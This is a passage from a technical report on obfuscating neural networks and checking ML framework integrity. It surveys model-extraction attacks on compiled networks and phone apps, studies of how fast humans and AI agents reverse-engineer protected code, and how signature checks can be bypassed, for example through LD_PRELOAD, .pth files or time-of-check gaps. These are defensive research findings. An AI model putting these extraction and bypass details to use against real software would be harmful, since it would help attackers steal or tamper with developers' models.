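The 98.5% applies to an attacker who can run the program. OLLVM, Tigress and Loki all stopped DnD completely, so they protect against someone who only reads the file. They also slowed the recording attack. Tigress raised the attack's time on the vision models from 38 minutes to 6.7 days, with 20 threads in parallel. But it also made one of the language models 633 times slower, a delay that the developer's users face with every prediction and the attacker faces only once.

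### An obfuscator designed for neural networks

NeuroShield works inside the TVM compiler, where it can change the network's operators before they become machine code. It makes three kinds of change.

NeuroShield first merges up to three complex operators into one function, or two in the larger language models, so the function's output no longer matches the formula of any single operator. Compilers already combine a convolution with the ReLU that follows it, but they rarely put two convolutions into one function. Merging reduced the number of functions in the vision models from 82 to 33. The number fell only from 464 to 426 in the language models, because they have many operators whose results go to several places, and such an operator cannot be merged with the next one.

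NeuroShield then adds fake operators. It runs the model on its training data and notes the range of one value in each operator's output. Suppose that value always lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and that the next real operator is a ReLU. The compiled program then contains:

```
if v < 1.5:      fake addition
elif v < 2.5:    real ReLU
else:            fake convolution
```

Genuine inputs lead to the ReLU. The random numbers that BTD supplies usually lead to a fake operator, so the analyst recovers the wrong formula. With two fakes for each of three real operators, a function has up to 27 paths. Unlike an opaque predicate, this test has no branch that an analyst can prove dead, because each one runs for some input.

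The third change reorders the loops. A normal convolution finishes one output value before it starts the next. After reordering, each pass adds one product to all the outputs, so none is complete until near the end, and the analyst has to record much more. Reordering alone did not prevent any recovery by BTD, but it made the attack about three times slower on vision models and four times slower on language models.

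With all three changes, BTD recovered 3.03% of the functions in vision models and 47.18% in language models. These percentages count merged functions, not the original operators. Run time rose by between 7.8% and 36.1%, and program files grew by between 9% and 202%. For one language model, AlBert, the researchers left out the reordering because it made the program about two and a half times slower.

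The fake operators can also cause errors. If a genuine input pushes the chosen value outside its recorded range, the program runs a fake operator and returns a wrong result without warning. On test data, the protein model's accuracy fell from 89.31% to 85.96%, while the other five models lost less than half a percentage point. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening the ranges by about 50%. That should make such errors rarer, but the scheme may still cause a few of the silent wrong answers that a developer might adopt it to prevent.

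### An attacker who knows about the fake operators

BTD was not designed to handle fake operators, so its failure is weak evidence of how an attacker who expects them would fare. Zhong and colleagues came closer to testing such an attacker when they gave angr, a symbolic execution tool, five days to work out every path through the functions of four models. It succeeded with 82 of 87 functions protected by Fusor and 1 of 34 protected by NeuroShield.

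An attacker who has a genuine input may not need every path, because that input follows the real one. Zhong and colleagues argue that attackers rarely know what a genuine input looks like. In their setup, users' devices prepare the data, and may run the first few layers, before sending the result to the compiled network. This argument is reasonable when an intruder has copied the network's program from a server.

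The obfuscation is much weaker against a device owner, who has the whole app and can point the camera at a face and record the numbers that reach each function. The fake operators then almost never run, which leaves merging as the main obstacle. Merging alone limited BTD to 4 of 33 functions in vision models and 265 of 426 in language models. But BTD is designed for functions with at most one complex operator, and an attacker who adapted it to merged functions might do better.

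### Stronger flattening

In *FlatD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues made an existing technique, control-flow flattening, harder to undo. An analyst can undo ordinary flattening by comparing the states that the pieces of code set with the list of states in the central loop. FlatD replaces the states in the list with hashes computed from the state and a secret number. The program calculates this number only when it runs, so the file on disk no longer shows which state leads where. FlatD then encodes the list and copies the code that reads it into every piece, which removes the central loop.

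The researchers tested FlatD on two networks, a digit recogniser and the image classifier VGG16, and measured only whether an attack could identify the type of each operator. The BTD attack identified 91% to 97% of them correctly after ordinary flattening and 38% to 65% after FlatD. The accuracy of LibSteal, an attack that relies on the loop structure of each function, fell from 58% to 25% on the digit recogniser and from 41% to 9% on VGG16. In a wider set of ten programs, the FlatD versions took 1.3 to 2.8 times as long to run as the originals and gave the same predictions on all 10,000 test images. Ordinary flattening completely broke one of those programs, MobileNet.

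However, Zhong and colleagues' extended BTD recovered every operator from flattened code. FlatD's hashes and address lookups only determine which piece of code runs next, so a backward trace from the output should discard them as well, though Zhang and colleagues did not test full recovery from a recorded run. FlatD is probably most useful against attackers who can read the program but not run it.

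### Models in phone apps

Most phone apps that use a neural network contain a model file and a framework library that reads it, rather than compiling the network into a program. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined how developers protected such files at a time when encryption was the usual method. They collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their model files.

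An app has to decrypt its model before using it, so Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phone and copied the models from memory. Their standard method was to wait until the app released a large block of memory and check whether it held a model, which by then was complete and readable. Two of their four fallback methods intercepted the framework functions that load or decrypt a model. These two failed if the developer had obfuscated the framework, because the researchers could not find the functions by name. The standard method still worked on obfuscated frameworks because it needed only the system's ordinary memory functions.

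Sun and colleagues report that they extracted models from 66% of the protected apps. They also report that the 18 distinct models they captured occur in 347 apps, or 43% of all apps with protected models. The 66% presumably refers only to the apps they attacked.

A thief can also use a model that is readable in memory, so later work tried to obfuscate the model itself. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) changes both the model file and the TensorFlow Lite library that reads it. It gives each layer a random name, such as "Tozwyu" for a convolution, and adds a copy of the convolution code to the library under that name. It moves the weights from the model file into this code. It also writes false output sizes into the file and adds connections and layers that the altered library ignores.

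The obfuscated versions of ten models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals for 1,000 random inputs. They took about 1% longer to run and used about 20% more memory. The library, originally 183 MB, grew by between 9 and 126 MB because every renamed layer needs its own code. The model files shrank to a few kilobytes, so the net increase was between 3 and 60 MB, which is a lot to add to a phone app.

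Like the custom inference library described earlier, the altered TensorFlow Lite prevents an attacker from simply replacing it with a version built from the public source. The attacker would first have to recover the layer functions and weights from the developer's version.

### Watching the library at work

In 2024, largely the same team (Zhou, Gao and colleagues) showed in *DynaMO* how to do this with dynamic instrumentation, which inserts extra code into a program while it runs. Their attack, DLModelExplorer, works because the obfuscated file must still name the library function for each layer. The name is random, but it leads to the right code. TensorFlow Lite's source code is public, so the attacker knows how such a function loads its weights and can copy them as they load.

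The attack finds the fake layers by making one layer at a time pass its input through unchanged. If the model's output stays the same, the layer was fake. The attack then identifies the remaining layers from the sizes of their inputs and outputs, or by feeding each layer's recorded inputs to known operators until one gives the same result as the layer.

DLModelExplorer recovered 98.76% of the weights in the ten models from the earlier study and named 98.39% of the layers correctly. It distinguished real layers from fake ones with 99.89% accuracy. The attack took 5 to 20 minutes per model. *ModelObfuscator* had suggested that developers also obfuscate the library's own code, but this test does not show how much that would have helped. The attack finds the step that loads the weights by searching for a known name, so renaming it would at least have forced the attacker to find the step another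 way, for example by matching the library to its public source.

The researchers' new defence, DynaMO, ensures that the weights in memory are not the original ones. It multiplies the weights of one layer by a random number $a$ and divides those of a later layer by the same number. For two layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$,

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{a}W_2\right)(aW_1x) = W_2W_1x.$$

Suppose the true weights are 0.8 and 3, and the input is 10, so the result is 24. With $a = 0.5$, the stored weights are 0.4 and 6, and the result is still 24. The library never restores the true weights, so there is no restoration step for instrumentation to intercept.

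Phone networks often use a version of ReLU that also cuts off values above a limit β. Scaling still works if $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and the network applies the limit again afterwards:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}_\beta\left(\tfrac{1}{a}\,\mathrm{ReLU}_\beta(ax)\right) = \mathrm{ReLU}_\beta(x).$$

With β = 6 and $a = 0.5$, halving turns an input of 4 into 2, and doubling restores it to 4. An input of 20 becomes 10, which the first limit cuts to 6. Doubling gives 12, which the second limit cuts to 6, the correct output. If $a$ were 2, an input of 4 would become 8, the first limit would cut it to 6, and halving would give 3 instead of 4.

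DynaMO also uses the extra layers for some of this scaling. Removing an extra layer changes the output, so the attack classifies it as a real layer. DLModelExplorer recognised 0.5% of the extra layers in DynaMO's models. It recovered 52.52% of the weights and named 57.60% of the layers. On a phone, 1,000 predictions took an average of 74.8 seconds, compared with 73.9 for the original models and 74.3 for *ModelObfuscator*. Memory use rose from 58.4 to 74.8 MB.

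The study also tests obfuscation against the method from *Smart App Attack*, in which Huang and Chen recommended obfuscating layer names but did not try it. The method looks for a similar public model by comparing features, and it could not extract the information it needed from models protected by either scheme. Two other kinds of parsing tool also failed.

Zhou and colleagues used the same attack before and after adding the new defence, and did not adapt the attack to coupled layers. Their measure counts a weight as recovered only if it is almost identical to the original. This overstates the protection against a thief who copies all the scaled weights and the extra layers, because the copied network has the same outputs as the original. Zhong and colleagues similarly object that when a scheme rearranges a network's structure, an attacker can still recover a more complicated model that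 does the same thing.

### Using the model without decoding it

A thief may be able to use an app's model without copying it. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that finds the functions through which an app's Java code passes data to its machine learning library, works out the order in which the app calls them, and calls them with its own input. If the app has a licence check, these calls usually include it, so the check succeeds as it would in normal use.

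The tool can find these functions because Android links Java to compiled code in a recognisable way, typically through compiled functions whose names begin with "Java_". It then traces the calls back to the part of the app that requests a prediction. It does not need meaningful names in the Java code or have to interpret the model file. Generating the script for one app took 63 seconds on average.

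Ren and colleagues tested 1,511 popular apps from September 2021. They succeeded with 1,250 (82.73%), counting a success only if their result matched the app's own.

| Group of apps | Tested | Reused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names obfuscated | 821 | 726 | 88.43% |
| Names not obfuscated | 690 | 524 | 75.94% |
| Model in a custom format | 1,025 | 940 | 91.71% |
| Model encrypted | 85 | 38 | 44.71% |
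| Model in a standard format | 401 | 274 | 68.33% |

The attack succeeded more often on obfuscated apps, but this does not mean that obfuscation helps attackers, because the groups contain different apps. The tool may work better on the commercial packages that some of the apps use. Still, the figures show no evidence that renaming hinders this attack. Encrypted models had the lowest success rate, although that group is small and may differ in other ways.

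"Obfuscated" here means only that the app has many very short class names. The study left out heavily protected apps that common tools could not unpack. In seven of the 50 failures that the researchers examined by hand, their tools could not process garbled code, which may mean that stronger obfuscation would have stopped more attempts.

### What a hijacker would need to know

How far these results apply to tampering depends on the change an attacker wants to make. An attacker who wants to alter a single layer, for example to make it ignore weak signals, must first find that layer. NeuroShield would make this much harder in a compiled vision model, at least for an attacker without genuine inputs. In an ordinary framework library, the attacker can match functions to the public source instead of reconstructing each formula.

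Luszczynski's attack on stock forecasts needs more knowledge, since it computes how the forecast responds to each input price. Hiding the weights and layers would obstruct that calculation. DynaMO would not obstruct it if the attacker copied the whole scaled network, because networks that compute the same function respond to changes in the input in the same way. An attacker who cannot copy the network can train a substitute on its answers. Ren and colleagues did this with an app that estimates whether a face is smiling, then used the substitute to design altered photographs and tried them on the original app. The success rate was 11% when they trained the substitute on 3,000 faces and 42% with 24,000.

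Attackers who tamper only with a model's input or output need to find where the app passes data to the model or receives the result, but they don't need the layers or weights. Ren and colleagues' tool searches for this place, and its high success rate is consistent with that of Sang and colleagues. Unlike Sang and colleagues, Ren and colleagues changed apps only while they were running on the researchers' own phone. To harm other people, a device owner would also have to repackage the app and persuade someone to install the copy.

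## How much time obfuscation costs human and AI attackers

The attacks on compiled networks were automated, but a hijacker is usually a person, perhaps helped by an AI agent. Researchers have now measured how long people and agents take to reverse-engineer programs.

### Students changing two Java programs

*A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments with 74 students at four universities. The students attacked a car-racing game of 1,215 lines and a chat client of 1,030 lines. They had the decompiled code, a debugger and two hours for each program. After answering two questions about how the code worked, they had to make two changes. In the game, for example, they had to stop the car from using up fuel and let it cut across the middle of the track. A change counted as correct if the altered program passed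 a test. These tasks are close to hijacking, because the program has to keep running while it does what the attacker wants.

Some students received clear code, some received code with meaningless names, and others received code with opaque predicates, which more than tripled its length. Three of the experiments compared one kind of obfuscation with clear code.

| Students | Obfuscation | Correct changes, clear | Correct changes, obfuscated | Mean time, clear | Mean time, obfuscated |
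|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's | Renaming | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 11.4 min | 14.8 min |
| 22 PhD | Renaming | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 | 4.5 min | 9.9 min |
| 16 master's | Opaque predicates | 21 of 32 | 22 of 28 | 5.6 min | 8.6 min |

The times cover only correct changes, so they exclude everyone who gave up or got it wrong. Renaming lowered the success rate in both groups and doubled the PhD students' time. The master's students were also slower, but that could be chance. Opaque predicates made correct changes take about 50% longer but did not lower the success rate. The other two experiments compared the two techniques directly and were mostly inconclusive, partly because the bachelor's students in one experiment made only 2 correct changes in 38 tries.

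Renaming, the simpler technique, did better than opaque predicates. The students' questionnaires suggest that this was because renaming made the relevant code hard to find, though few students had trouble changing it once they had found it. Opaque predicates left the names in place, and running the program showed which branches were real.

These students had no public source code to consult, so the result applies better to a developer's private code around a framework than to an open-source framework.

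Ceccato and colleagues also looked at the fastest attacker, because one person who breaks a protection can share the result with everyone else. The fastest PhD student opened the shortcut across the track in 1 minute on clear code and 10 minutes on renamed code. But in another task, giving every chat message a false time, the fastest student took 3 minutes on clear code and 1 minute on renamed code. With so few people per task, the fastest times depend heavily on who got which version.

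Obfuscating a program's data may slow attackers more. Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella tested VarMerge, which combines separate variables into one, on two C programs (*Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, 2016). Students working on the obfuscated versions made a sixth as many successful attacks in a given time as those working on the unobfuscated ones.

### Professional testers and an amateur

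Companies that buy protection worry more about professional attackers than about students. *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks*, by Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, describes how professionals worked in Aspire, a software protection project funded by the European Union. Three security companies each used the project's tools to protect one of their own Android apps: a media player, a licence manager and a generator of one-time passwords. The apps ranged from about 6,500 to 338,000 lines. Each company's team of penetration testers (people paid to break into systems) then worked on its app full-time for 30 days.

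The teams would not let anyone record them, so the only evidence is the reports they wrote afterwards. None of the reports gave the proportion of time spent on each activity, so the hours that each protection added are unknown. The study also doesn't report how often attackers avoided protected code instead of decoding it. But the testers clearly preferred the easiest route. They regarded undoing a protection as difficult and laborious, and they estimated the effort before each step. They often left the obfuscation in place and instead changed values while the program ran, replaced the system functions that a protection relied on, or ran one piece of the app on its own.

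The project also published eight small programs, each 78 to 209 lines long before protection code was added. Each program contained a secret key of 64 characters, and the first person to find it won €200. One experienced amateur broke five of the eight. The protections on those five included virtualisation, encoded data, tangled control flow and white-box cryptography, which hides a key inside the code of a cipher. In one case the amateur guessed instead of decoding the protections, which was quick enough because the cipher handled each block of 16 bytes separately.

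According to the study's descriptions, all three unbroken programs depended on a server. Two downloaded part of their code while running, and the third sent each character of the key to the server for checking. This suggests that keeping part of a program off the attacker's machine helps more than obfuscating the part that is on it. The evidence is weak, though, because the amateur also reported a fault in a networking library, blamed it on the test device, and may have failed to break some of the programs because of it.

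### AI agents as reverse engineers

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on two small compiled programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. Each analysis could earn up to seven points for what it explained correctly. The ten strongest people, chosen by points per minute, averaged 6.7 on one program and 5.5 on the other. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.8 and 6.0, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 did about as well. The other six models did worse. The three best models took around 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it without a provider's safeguards.

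Those programs were not obfuscated. For protected programs, the best measurements come from Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. They had experts write 19 new programs, averaging 16,900 lines, so that no model could have seen the code in training. They also built 44 custom protection techniques. They then compiled the programs into 262 versions, some protected and some not, with six graded tasks for each.

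In the standard test, which capped spending and left the providers' safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the versions and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. With no budget limit or safeguards, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.2%, counting the best of four attempts.

The protections reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6 on otherwise identical builds, and weaker models' scores fell almost to zero. GPT-6 Astra kept most of its score, but each point cost 1.5 times as much. For weaker models, the cost per point rose by up to 35.3 times.

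GPT-6 Astra's result depends on someone picking the right answer from the four attempts, which Spence and colleagues describe as a remaining problem. A hijacker would often find this easy. For example, someone who wants to bias a forecast upward can run the altered framework and check whether the forecast rises.

Compiler optimisation, which makes code hard for people to read, hardly affected the agents, but removing function names affected them a lot. In an early version of the tests, the name of a hidden feature was still readable in the compiled file, so an agent found the feature by searching the text, without analysing any code. The agents, like the students, relied on names to navigate the code, and the public release of an open-source framework would supply those names.

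### Which transformations still slow AI models

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* reports costs for individual transformations. In April 2026 the company asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover an eight-character password from a small program that the Tigress obfuscator had protected in different ways. Stronger models have appeared since, so the failures below may not apply to current agents, and the relative costs are more informative.

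| Protection | Result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Solved | $0.43 | 2 min |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic | Solved | $0.47 | 2 min |
| Flattening | Solved | $1.27 | 7 min |
| Virtualisation | Solved | $6.00 | 25 min |
| Flattening and mixed Boolean-arithmetic, strongest settings | Solved | $6.60 | 35 min |
| Machine code generated while the program runs | Failed | $5.90 | 32 min |
| Two layers of virtualisation | Stopped | about $6 | not given |

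The model solved 8 of the 20 versions that Elastic could evaluate in the main test, and none of the seven with the heaviest combinations. A second copy of the model stopped attempts that seemed stuck, so some failures reflect a limit on spending. The model also could not run the program, a restriction few real attackers face.

That restriction matters most for a protection that Elastic developed with the same model. The protection wraps the program in 100,000 layers of encryption, each hiding part of the key to the next. The model worked out the scheme but used up its budget trying to repeat the decryption in slow Python code. An attacker who can run the program avoids this work, as is also true of ordinary packing.

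Studies differ on how much encryption hinders language models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) reports that most models still found the addresses hidden in malicious code after heavy restructuring, but missed more than 95% of them once the code encrypted them, even with a trivial cipher whose key was in the same file. One model, Grok, still found them all. In *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), by contrast, encrypting text inside programs made little difference when two open models, Qwen and OLMo, had to recover the meaning of renamed code. Rewriting the control flow caused most of the drop in their performance.

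The results probably differ because the encrypted text was the answer to the task in the first study and only a clue in the second. Someone hijacking a framework wants to know what a function does and seldom needs a secret string, so the second study is closer to that case. But Hu and colleagues consider flattening and opaque predicates less effective on neural-network code, because its control flow is simple.

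Malware analysts see the same change. XLoader is a malware family whose code is encrypted in several layers with different keys and decrypted only while it runs. *Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes generative AI replacing days of manual analysis. Early in 2026, a customer told the security company Quarkslab that obfuscation was obsolete because a model had reverse-engineered one of the customer's protected libraries. After a couple of weeks of its own tests, Quarkslab concluded that the customer was "not right, but not entirely wrong either". The measurements by Spence and colleagues support much the same view.

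### Weaknesses in the evidence

None of these experiments used a complete machine learning framework. The nearest are the model-copying tests on compiled networks and TensorFlow Lite.

There is also no agreed way to test a protection. In *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, De Sutter and colleagues attribute this partly to the many ways attackers can reach their goal. They undertook the survey because specialists had long been uneasy about how their field evaluated its work but had only anecdotes as evidence. The experiments in this section lend some support to their concern.

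The programs in these tests were far smaller than a framework, so finding the right function in a framework should take longer. The students attacked about a thousand lines, the amateur at most 209, and Elastic's model a single password check. Spence and colleagues list three earlier sets of reverse-engineering tests for AI agents, whose programs averaged between 36 and 526 lines. In a study of 4,000 real programs by Doria and colleagues, the decompiled code of 1.9% to 39.1% of them, depending on the type of program, was too long for a model that can read a million tokens (word fragments) at once. An agent attacking a large library would therefore have to search it piece by piece.

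The simulated attackers are often weak, too. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) says that researchers usually judge obfuscation by automatic measures of complexity or by assuming what an attacker would find difficult. Results for AI models also go out of date quickly. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) uses more than two million obfuscated programs, but the models it tests include GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are now far behind the best models.

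Tests against attackers who know the protection and have adapted their tools to it are the rarest. For example, nobody adapted the automated attack on NeuroShield to merged functions. Aspire's amateur attacker came closer to doing this by reusing on later programs what had worked on earlier ones.

The small programs in these experiments make attacks look faster than they would be on a framework, while the inexperienced or unprepared attackers make the protection look stronger than it is. The measured factors of 1.5, 2 or 6 are therefore poor predictions for PyTorch. They do suggest that obfuscation often multiplies attack time by a modest factor that depends heavily on the attacker.

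### Cost per target and different builds

Whether extra work deters an attacker also depends on how many installations the attacker can reach by doing it once. If defeating a protection takes $C$ hours and the result works on $N$ identical installations, the attacker spends $C/N$ hours per installation.

In a hypothetical example, a supplier sells an obfuscated framework to 100 customers, who each install it on 100 machines. An attacker needs 80 hours to find the right function and alter it. If every customer has the same build, the attack takes an average of about 29 seconds per machine (80 hours divided by 10,000 machines). Obfuscation that doubled the 80 hours would raise the average to about 58 seconds.

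The supplier could instead obfuscate the framework separately for each customer, so that a change prepared for one build does not fit another. With $B$ builds, and $r$ hours to repeat the attack on each further build, the cost per target becomes

$$\frac{C + (B-1)\,r}{N}.$$

Everything now depends on $r$, as these invented cases show.

| Builds | Work on each further build | Attacker's total | Cost per machine |
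|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 80 hours | 29 seconds |
| 100 | 80 hours (nothing carries over) | 8,000 hours | 48 minutes |
| 100 | 4 hours | 476 hours | 2 min 51 s |
| 100 | 3 minutes (a script does it) | 85 hours | 31 seconds |

In the first family of student experiments, practice on one program made participants noticeably faster on the next if the code was clear, but hardly any faster if it was obfuscated. This suggests that $r$ is high, at least for beginners, although the second program was not a new build of the first.

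The Aspire project gave each participant in its public challenge a copy with its own key and its own random choices in the obfuscation. Experienced attackers still recognised protections they had seen before and could reuse their methods. The project had deliberately limited the random variation so that all copies needed the same kind of attack. Deeper variation might have made reuse harder. The professional teams also preferred to automate their attacks, which takes longer the first time but makes $r$ smaller afterwards.

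AI agents could reduce $r$ further, since an agent can analyse each build from the beginning and boredom doesn't slow it down. If running an agent cost $10 per build (another invented figure), analysing all 100 builds would cost $1,000.

Making obfuscated builds takes less of the defender's time and money than the rest of the work. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a tool that uses an AI agent to rewrite programs so that other models find fewer flaws in them. The tool took a median of 12 minutes and $1.31 per program, plus a one-time $731 to develop its rules. A conventional obfuscator took less than a minute on average.

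Testing and support take more time. Suppose each build needs two hours of a tester's time and the supplier releases six versions a year. Testing one build per release then takes 12 hours a year, and testing 100 takes 1,200. Each build also needs its own signed hashes and table for translating crash reports, and the supplier has to release an urgent security fix as 100 separate builds. The attacker also has to start on new builds after every release, but only for the customers worth attacking.

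An attacker who targets a single customer spends the full 80 hours whether or not customers share a build, and malware on the customer's machine can read the right build there. The only advantage of a shared build to this attacker is the chance to practise on someone else's copy. Different builds would help more if each had self-checks hidden in different places, because the attacker would have to find them again every time. Different builds do not raise $r$ at all for a hijacker who edits the Python code around the framework, provided that code is the same for every customer.

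## How a runtime signature check works, and which files it must cover

A runtime signature check can catch edits to the plain Python code around a framework, which obfuscation does little to protect. But it can only catch changes to files it covers, and a framework loads code from many places outside its own folder.

### From a list of files to a refusal

The developer prepares the check when releasing a version. A script computes the hash of every file in the framework's folder and writes each path and hash into a list, called a manifest. The developer signs the manifest with the private key and ships the manifest, the signature and the public key with the framework. One signature is enough for thousands of files because the signed manifest contains each file's hash.

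Each time the framework starts, a piece of code called the verifier does three things:

1. It checks the signature on the list with the public key, and stops if the signature is invalid.
2. It hashes each file that the program is about to load and compares the result with the list.
3. It refuses any file whose hash differs, and any file that is not on the list.

Developers can easily forget the last rule, but a verifier that checks only the files on its list will miss any file an intruder has added.

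For example, a forecasting package multiplies prices by a scale factor. An intruder changes one line of `scale.py` so that the code also multiplies them by 1.02. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed list | Hash of the file on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `__init__.py` | 4be1… | 4be1… | Load |
| `scale.py` | 9f3c… | 02d7… | Refuse |
| `libforecast.so` | c810… | c810… | Load |

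The intruder can try to hide the edit by writing 02d7… into the list, but this invalidates the list's signature, so the check fails at step 1. Signing the new list with another private key fails too, because the verifier uses the developer's public key. But if the intruder can also replace the public key, all three steps succeed. The key and the verifier must therefore be stored somewhere the intruder cannot write.

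### What the mathematics guarantees

Let $H$ be the hash function and $f_1, \dots, f_n$ the files at paths $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The developer computes

$$L = \bigl((p_1, H(f_1)), \dots, (p_n, H(f_n))\bigr), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(L),$$

where $sk$ is the private key. With the public key $pk$, the verifier accepts a file $f'$ at path $p_i$ only if $\mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(L, \sigma) = 1$ and $H(f')$ equals the hash listed for $p_i$.

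To get a changed file accepted, an attacker must either give it the same hash as the original or forge the developer's signature on a different list of file hashes. With SHA-256, a common hash function, finding a second file with a given hash takes about $2^{256}$ attempts, or roughly $10^{77}$. Under the usual definition, a signature scheme is secure if an attacker who can get signatures on any lists they like still has only a negligible chance of signing a new one. Nobody has proved that the schemes in use meet this standard, so confidence in them comes from many years of failed attacks.

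An attacker who can write a file before the developer signs it has an easier task. The attacker can look for any two files with the same hash, one harmless and one harmful, then submit the harmless one for signing and swap in the harmful one later. For SHA-256 this takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, which is still impractical. Researchers have found different files with the same hash for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a signed list should not use them.

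The guarantee also requires that only the developer has the private key. The verifier must be unaltered, have the genuine public key, and hash the same bytes that the computer then executes. The list must have been correct when the developer signed it, and it must be current, because an old list for a version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature.

### The delay at start-up

We assume that a PyTorch installation with its graphics libraries takes up 6 GB in 15,000 files, and that a typical program loads 2.4 GB of these files, including 0.15 GB of Python code. We also assume that the disk delivers 0.5 GB per second and that one processor core hashes 1.5 GB per second. Checking the signature itself takes about a millisecond, so nearly all of the delay comes from reading and hashing the files.

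| What the verifier hashes | Size | Delay if the files are already in memory | Delay if they come from disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole installation | 6 GB | 4 s | 12 s |
| Only the files this program loads | 2.4 GB | 1.6 s | 4.8 s |
| Only the Python code it loads | 0.15 GB | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |

A four-second delay hardly matters for a server that starts once a day, but it adds up to 33 minutes a day for a command-line tool that starts 500 times. The check in the last row causes only a short delay, but it would miss an altered matrix-multiplication library.

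Linux can spread the checking over the whole run with fs-verity, which protects individual files. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page explains that the kernel (the core of the operating system) builds a tree of hashes for a file once, usually over blocks of 4,096 bytes. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit into one block. The kernel then hashes those blocks of hashes, and repeats this until a single block remains.

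For a library of 1 GiB, the levels shrink from 262,144 blocks of data to 2,048 blocks of hashes, then 16, then 1. The tree takes up about 8 MB. When the program reads one block of the library, the kernel hashes that block and at most three blocks of the tree, or 16 KB in total, and compares the result with the hash at the top. It never hashes parts of the library that no program reads. A verifier can get the file's overall fingerprint immediately at any time, whatever the file's size, and check a signature over it.

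### Everything that influences one run

Suppose someone types `python forecast.py`, and this program imports PyTorch. The computer loads code from several places before PyTorch computes anything.

On Linux, the dynamic linker loads a program's compiled libraries. Before Python starts, the linker reads a setting, the environment variable `LD_PRELOAD`, which names a library to load before all others. If an attacker sets it to a library containing a function with the same name as one in the framework, the program may call the attacker's version, even though every file in the framework's folder still matches the list. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* page gives this variable as an example of a "trivial bypass" on systems that do not check libraries.

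Python then looks for start-up files, including `.pth` files in its package folders, which can contain lines of code for Python to execute. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the proposal that added security monitoring to Python, shows how one such line could replace a whole monitoring module with an imitation that does nothing. Dower therefore put the monitoring functions into `sys`, a built-in module that is harder to imitate. Start-up files run before the first line of `forecast.py`, and therefore before any check inside the framework.

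Python finds PyTorch by searching a list of folders and taking the first match. Dower notes that developers often make Python load the wrong file by accident, for example by naming a script `random.py`, which Python then loads instead of the standard module of that name. An intruder can do the same deliberately with a folder called `torch`. The signed copy of PyTorch stays intact but unused, so the verifier has to check the file that Python found.

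Python also keeps a compiled copy (bytecode) of each source file so that it can start faster. By default, it uses the source file's size and modification time to decide whether the copy is up to date. An intruder can therefore alter the copy without changing the source. The developer can't easily list these copies because the user's machine often creates them, in a format that depends on its version of Python. The developer can ship fixed copies and list those. Otherwise, whoever installs the framework can sign the copies or store them where the intruder can't write.

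PyTorch's compiled libraries load other libraries by name, such as those for mathematics and the system's C library. Running on a graphics processor also requires the vendor's libraries, some of which come with the framework and some with the system's driver. The framework may also compile small programs for the graphics processor on the user's machine and save them for later, so the developer cannot list their hashes in advance.

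The last group of files to cover is extensions. A check that covers ONNX Runtime but not its extensions would miss the malicious extension that Rahaman and colleagues built. The framework's developer usually hasn't seen a given extension and can't vouch for it.

A framework's developer would find it hard to supply a complete list, because they do not know which Python version, graphics driver or extensions a customer has. The organisation that runs the framework can make its own list for the whole environment, sign it with its own key, and repeat this after every update.

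### The gap between checking a file and using it

If a verifier hashes a file and Python then opens it again, the second read may return different bytes. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In the example above, hashing the whole installation takes 4 seconds, so an intruder has almost that long to change the first file after the verifier has checked it. The intruder can then restore the original so that a later check doesn't detect the change.

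For Python source, the verifier can close the gap by reading each file only once. Python 3.8 introduced `io.open_code`, which the import system uses to open code files. Someone who builds Python into a product can attach a hook, which is their own code that runs when this function is called. The hook reads the file, checks its hash, and gives Python the same bytes from memory. Dower and Christian Heimes, another Python developer, listed this option in their talk *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python* (2019).

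This does not work for compiled libraries, because the operating system loads them. Heimes (2019) pointed out in *PEP 578*, a mailing-list discussion of the proposal, that the standard loading function on Linux takes a file name, not a file the program has already opened. A program can check the file with that name, but the system then looks up the name again and may find a different file.

Even an open file can change if another program is writing to it. In August 2025, the Linux developer Mickaël Salaün proposed letting an interpreter such as Python block writes to a script while reading it (Salaün, 2025, *Add O_DENY_WRITE*). In the same thread, another developer, Christian Brauner, rejected the idea because it would let any program make files unwritable, which would break existing software. A third, Aleksa Sarai, replied that anyone who needs such a guarantee would probably use fs-verity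 or dm-verity, which make the files read-only anyway.

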